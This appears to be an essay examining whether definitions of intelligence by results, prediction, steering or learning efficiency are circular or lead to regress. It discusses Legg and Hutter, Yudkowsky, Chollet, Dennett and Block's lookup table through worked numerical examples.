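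The answer still depends on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky points out that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as if it were a machine with moving parts, without needing to mention goals. On Sutton's definition, a person would then have goals from their neighbours' point of view but not from that mind's, although their behaviour was the same. This result is odd, but it does not make the definition circular.

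### Rewards in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ that a computer could simulate.

Here π is the agent's policy, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in Solomonoff's prior. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

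Prediction might enter the definition through the value V. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing "one" wins half the time, while guessing at random wins a third of the time. A player who always guesses "one" gets the same V whether they worked out the odds or simply like the number. V is calculated from the coins' probabilities, which the player need not know.

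If the coins land heads 90% of the time, the player who always guesses "one" wins only 18% of games. A player who notices the bias and switches to "two" wins 81%. A fixed habit rarely suits many environments, so the sum favours agents that learn, even though the formula has no term for learning.

The weights also matter. Suppose there were only three environments, with the following complexities and rewards:

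| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button always pays | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating between two buttons pays | 8 | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chess | 20 | about 1/1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.0035 | 0.0262 |

The simple learner scores more than seven times as high, although it cannot play chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a program that only keeps statistics on which actions have earned reward. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

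The argument for the weights uses the word "intelligent", although no term in the formula has that meaning. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for following Occam's razor because people generally consider this "the rational and intelligent thing to do". Their example is a test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

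This does not make the definition circular. Anyone who defines a familiar word has to start from how people already use it. Joseph Chen borrows a similar rule from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who required a scientific definition to stay close to ordinary usage in most cases. If intelligence were defined as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, it would be easy to measure, but nobody would recognise it as intelligence. However, Legg and Hutter chose the weights so that agents that prefer simple hypotheses would score highly, so they cannot cite those scores as evidence that preferring simple hypotheses is intelligent.

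The definition does presuppose a choice of what earns a reward and a choice of reference machine, which affects the weights as it affects AIXI's prior. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. These are reasons to doubt whether the score measures the right thing, or whether anyone could use it, but none of them involves knowing in advance which agents are intelligent.

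### How small a target

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky measures how unlikely it is that a result at least as good would have come about by chance. If all outcomes count equally, an agent's *optimisation power* in bits is

log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose a courier has eight parcels to deliver and picks the tenth shortest of the 40,320 possible delivery orders. Ten orders are at least that short, so the choice is one in 4,032, or about 12 bits. The shortest order would have scored about 15.3 bits. We can calculate this by ranking and counting the outcomes, without knowing how the courier decided.

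The measure can still presuppose intelligence, depending on which orders one counts. Suppose one counts only the 100 orders that a sensible driver would consider, and these include the ten best. The same choice is then worth only 3.3 bits. Yudkowsky notes that people often judge machines this way, ignoring any solution that seems obvious to a human, and he thinks this partly explains why some of them saw no progress in AI. This score is circular if sensible drivers can be identified only by their intelligence. Counting every possible order avoids the circularity but gives credit for avoiding routes that no driver would take.

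When an agent's actions have uncertain results, the person measuring its success also has to know how likely each result is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several formulas for measuring optimisation, starts by assuming a probability distribution over outcomes for each action and another for what would happen by default. So the charge that these definitions presuppose prediction is partly right, but it applies to the person taking the measurement. The agent itself may not have these probabilities.

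Yudkowsky distinguishes these bits from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning steering towards goals in many areas without using too many resources. A reader pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. The essay *playing taboo with intelligence* gives the example of someone who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates and can suddenly achieve far more, but has not become more intelligent. It proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

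Legg and Hutter reject this remedy. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just for having a smaller brain. Their own framework can handle the ten billion dollars differently. The agent in it only chooses actions, so money belongs to the environment, and two agents can be compared by giving them the same amount. This seems the better answer for money, but it doesn't help with computing power, which is part of the agent. The two sides disagree about whether "intelligence" should take computing power into account.

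### Prediction, steering and their scores

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later divided the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards chosen outcomes. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that "an intelligent device is anything that does intelligence's work". That sentence is circular on its own, and becomes a definition only because the supplement describes the work in other terms, as prediction and steering. A physicist might similarly define an engine as anything that turns other forms of energy into motion, whatever its mechanism.

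Whether this succeeds depends on whether anyone can recognise good prediction without recognising intelligence first. A suitable scoring rule makes this possible. Suppose a forecaster thinks a blue sky has a probability of 0.8. If the score is simply the probability given to what happens, honesty earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming to be certain of blue earns 0.8. That rule rewards exaggeration. If the forecaster instead loses −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability given to what happens, the results are:

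| Stated probability of blue | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 1 | infinite |

The forecaster now does best by stating the probability they actually believe. The loss depends only on the stated probability and the colour of the sky, so step 3 of the charge does not make the definition circular. Even if predicting well is intelligence, we can define predicting well without using the word "intelligence".

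Steering has no comparable score until someone specifies a goal. In the supplement's example, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If both end up with pineapple, Bob has steered well and Alice badly.

This dependence on goals is one reason to define intelligence by prediction alone. The computer scientist David Gamez has proposed a measure based on how accurately a system predicts, because he thinks measures that rely on goals and rewards have serious problems. His measure is no more circular than the logarithmic score.

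Joseph Chen argues that definitions based on prediction do not adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits, so he adds the ability to benefit from predictions as a second component. Ma and Narayanan (2026) similarly argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that a purely predictive model captures which events tend to follow which, but does not rank any of them as good or bad. They therefore require motivation, an understanding of causes and learning from experience as well as prediction.

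These objections are convincing for agents. An accurate forecast that the ice will break is useful to a courier, a skater and a fisherman, but they will do different things with it. Each of them also has several goals, and the forecast does not determine how to trade one against another. Some of the AI agents that had an exact simulator chose no better with it, so an agent can have accurate predictions without making better choices. But adding "and benefits from its predictions" to the definition makes it a definition by results again, and it must then specify what counts as a benefit.

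### Learning from little

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) complains that AI researchers, lacking an explicit definition, have relied on hidden ones, such as the assumption that beating people at board games shows intelligence. Chollet's alternative is *skill-acquisition efficiency*. A system can buy skill at almost any fixed task with enough practice or built-in knowledge, so he measures how much skill it gains from how little. In simplified form, each task contributes

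skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has practised. Suppose two learners both reach a skill of 0.8 at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.7. The first scores (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5, although they now perform equally well.

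Chollet's formula would be circular if a difficult task meant one that takes a lot of intelligence, because the formula would then use what it is supposed to define. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky's definition of intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems could be circular for the same reason. Chollet avoids this by defining difficulty in terms of the lengths of programs. A task is difficult if the shortest program that handles the practice cases is of little help in building one that handles the test cases. He defines prior knowledge and experience in similar terms. Like K in Legg and Hutter's formula, these lengths are impossible to calculate in general, so a practical test has to estimate them.

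The definition therefore requires a lot of information about the system's past. An examiner who sees only a finished performance cannot tell whether the system learned from ten examples or ten million. Legg and Hutter also see intelligence as learning quickly, but they measure it by the reward an agent loses while learning.

### A staff of simpletons

The charge of infinite regress concerns mechanisms, not definitions. If an agent chooses well because some part of it predicts well, that part needs explaining too. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* adds that steering and prediction depend on each other, because good prediction also takes steering. A physicist who wants to predict something may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Choosing which thoughts to pursue is also a kind of steering.

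Philosophers often describe this problem with a *homunculus*, a little person inside the head who looks at the incoming pictures and decides what to do. The little person would need another inside their own head. In the 1970s, Dennett argued that homunculi are harmless as long as each is stupider than the whole it helps to explain. A theorist can replace a clever homunculus with a team of duller ones, then each of those with a team of still duller ones, and stop when the jobs are so simple that a machine can do them.

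The courier's estimate of whether the bridge will hold shows how this works:

1. The whole system estimates the probability that a heavy van will get across.
2. One part picks out the records of heavy vans, another counts them, a third counts the safe crossings, and a fourth divides one count by the other.
3. The part that divides does so by subtracting repeatedly, one digit at a time.
4. Each digit operation uses a few switches, and each switch turns on or off according to its inputs.

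The system as a whole makes a prediction, but its individual switches don't, so the regress ends after four levels. Steering can be divided in a similar way, with one part that lists actions, one that attaches an estimate to each, and one that finds the largest number. Prediction and steering can also take turns, so neither has to be complete before the other starts. For example, a program can use a rough prediction to choose an experiment, then use the result to improve the prediction.

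This answers the regress in principle, because it shows that a predictor can consist of parts that need no intelligence. Someone still had to choose to sort the records by weight instead of by the colour of the van. That choice is an inductive bias, and blind processes such as natural selection can supply such a bias without predicting anything.

Neural networks show that the answer also works in practice, though less satisfyingly. A network predicts by doing enormous numbers of multiplications, additions and similar steps, none of which takes intelligence, so we can be sure that the regress ends. But Dennett's method was meant to give an explanation at every level, and researchers have identified only some of the jobs done between the arithmetic and the finished prediction, so they don't fully understand how the prediction works.

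### The sleeping power of a chess champion

*The Futility of Intelligence*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, applies the complaint in Molière's joke to the word "intelligence". It proposes replacing the word with "magic", so that "The AI will use its superior intelligence to improve itself" becomes "the AI will use magic to improve itself". The essay claims that the two sentences convey the same amount of information. Neither mentions an algorithm or supports any new prediction.

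A reader replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". "The cheetah won because it was fast" rules out a head start and lazy opponents as explanations, even though it does not explain how a cheetah's muscles work. In the same way, attributing a general's victories to intelligence rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck.

Even the claim that opium causes sleep because it has a "sleeping power" has some content. It places the cause in the drug rather than in the patient's tiredness, and it implies that another dose will probably work too. But it does not explain how opium acts on the brain.

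Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* argues that calling someone intelligent can support real predictions. A weak chess player cannot predict Kasparov's moves, and would guess the same moves for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, but the player can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city may not know which way a friend will turn at each junction, yet still be confident that the friend will get them to the airport. To predict this, the visitor must know what the friend wants and that the friend is good at getting it.

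Explaining a success by intelligence requires evidence from something other than that success. Suppose a general wins four evenly matched battles. A general with no special talent would do this one time in 16. If half of all generals were so gifted that they always won, the probability that this one was gifted would be 16/17, or about 94%. If only one in a hundred were, it would be about 14%. Calling the general a genius because of the four victories, and then explaining the victories by genius, adds no information beyond the victories themselves, but a fifth battle would test the claim.

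A broad definition of intelligence gives the word more content than a narrow one. If intelligence were only the ability to win at chess, "Kasparov won because he is intelligent" would mean little more than that he won because he is good at winning. If it is the ability to do well at many things, the sentence also implies that he would do well at other tasks. There is some evidence that people's abilities are linked in this way. Legg and Hutter recount the psychologist Charles Spearman's finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

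For machines, test scores might not predict performance on other tasks. Legg and Hutter imagine a computer that contains separate programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be "next to useless" at everything else. Its score would accurately describe its past results but poorly predict how it would do on new tasks.

The best remaining objection to definitions by results is that they can identify intelligent systems correctly without explaining any of them. *Defining intelligence* makes much the same point from an engineer's perspective. McCarthy thought that defining intelligence was "not very fruitful" for AI, which needed to identify separate mechanisms, such as searching through possible moves, matching patterns and learning from experience.

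The objection is correct, but it is a problem only for someone who offers the definition as a theory of how intelligence works. An agent can follow the instruction "Choose the action with the best predicted result" only if it already has the predictions. A definition can still be useful without explaining what it defines. People used thermometers to compare temperatures long before physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules, and the measurements helped the physicists find that explanation.

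### Block's table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a computer. The machine contains a list of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever the judge types something, the machine only finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. Block held that such a machine would have no intelligence of its own, however well it talked, and that the intelligence in its replies would be that of the people who wrote the list.

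Legg and Hutter accept that a table could also get a high score on their measure. They care about how well a system works, so if it can solve a huge range of problems, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers".

The table is strong evidence that their definition is not circular. It meets the definition by looking up answers, without comparing actions or predicting anything. If the definition already assumed intelligence, a system without any could not meet it. But the table also suggests that the definition is too broad. Anyone who agrees with Block that the table is not intelligent must conclude that good results are not enough for intelligence.

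The people who wrote the table presumably had to predict which replies would make sense. A random process could also have produced the same table, though this is extremely unlikely. The table would then perform just as well without anyone having predicted anything.

Legg and Hutter's treatment of luck makes this case awkward for them. They describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the note every time, except that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern says no to the thirteenth and survives. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck" and hold that yes was the more intelligent answer. Averaging over many environments removes this kind of luck, since a player who ignores obvious patterns will usually lose, but it does not remove the luck of the random table, which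 is right everywhere.

Other definitions exclude the table by looking beyond its results. On Chollet's measure it scores close to zero, because its makers put in all the answers beforehand and it never has to generalise. It also does badly on measures that divide optimisation power by resources. Legg and Hutter mention a proposal by the computer scientist David Dowe to require a compressed representation of the subject, which a plain list does not have. These definitions come closer to Block's intuition, but they require the examiner to know something about how the system works or where it came from. None of them is circular as a result, because storage, experience and compression can all be measured in bits.

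In practice, a machine usually cannot succeed by looking up stored replies, because the table would be too large. If the judge chose from only 1,000 possible messages at each of 20 turns, the table would need replies for 10⁶⁰ different conversations, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real machine that converses well for that long must produce good replies to conversations that nobody stored in it, so its success is good evidence that it generalises. But this inference relies on a limit to how much a machine can store, and a definition that mentions only results does not include that limit.
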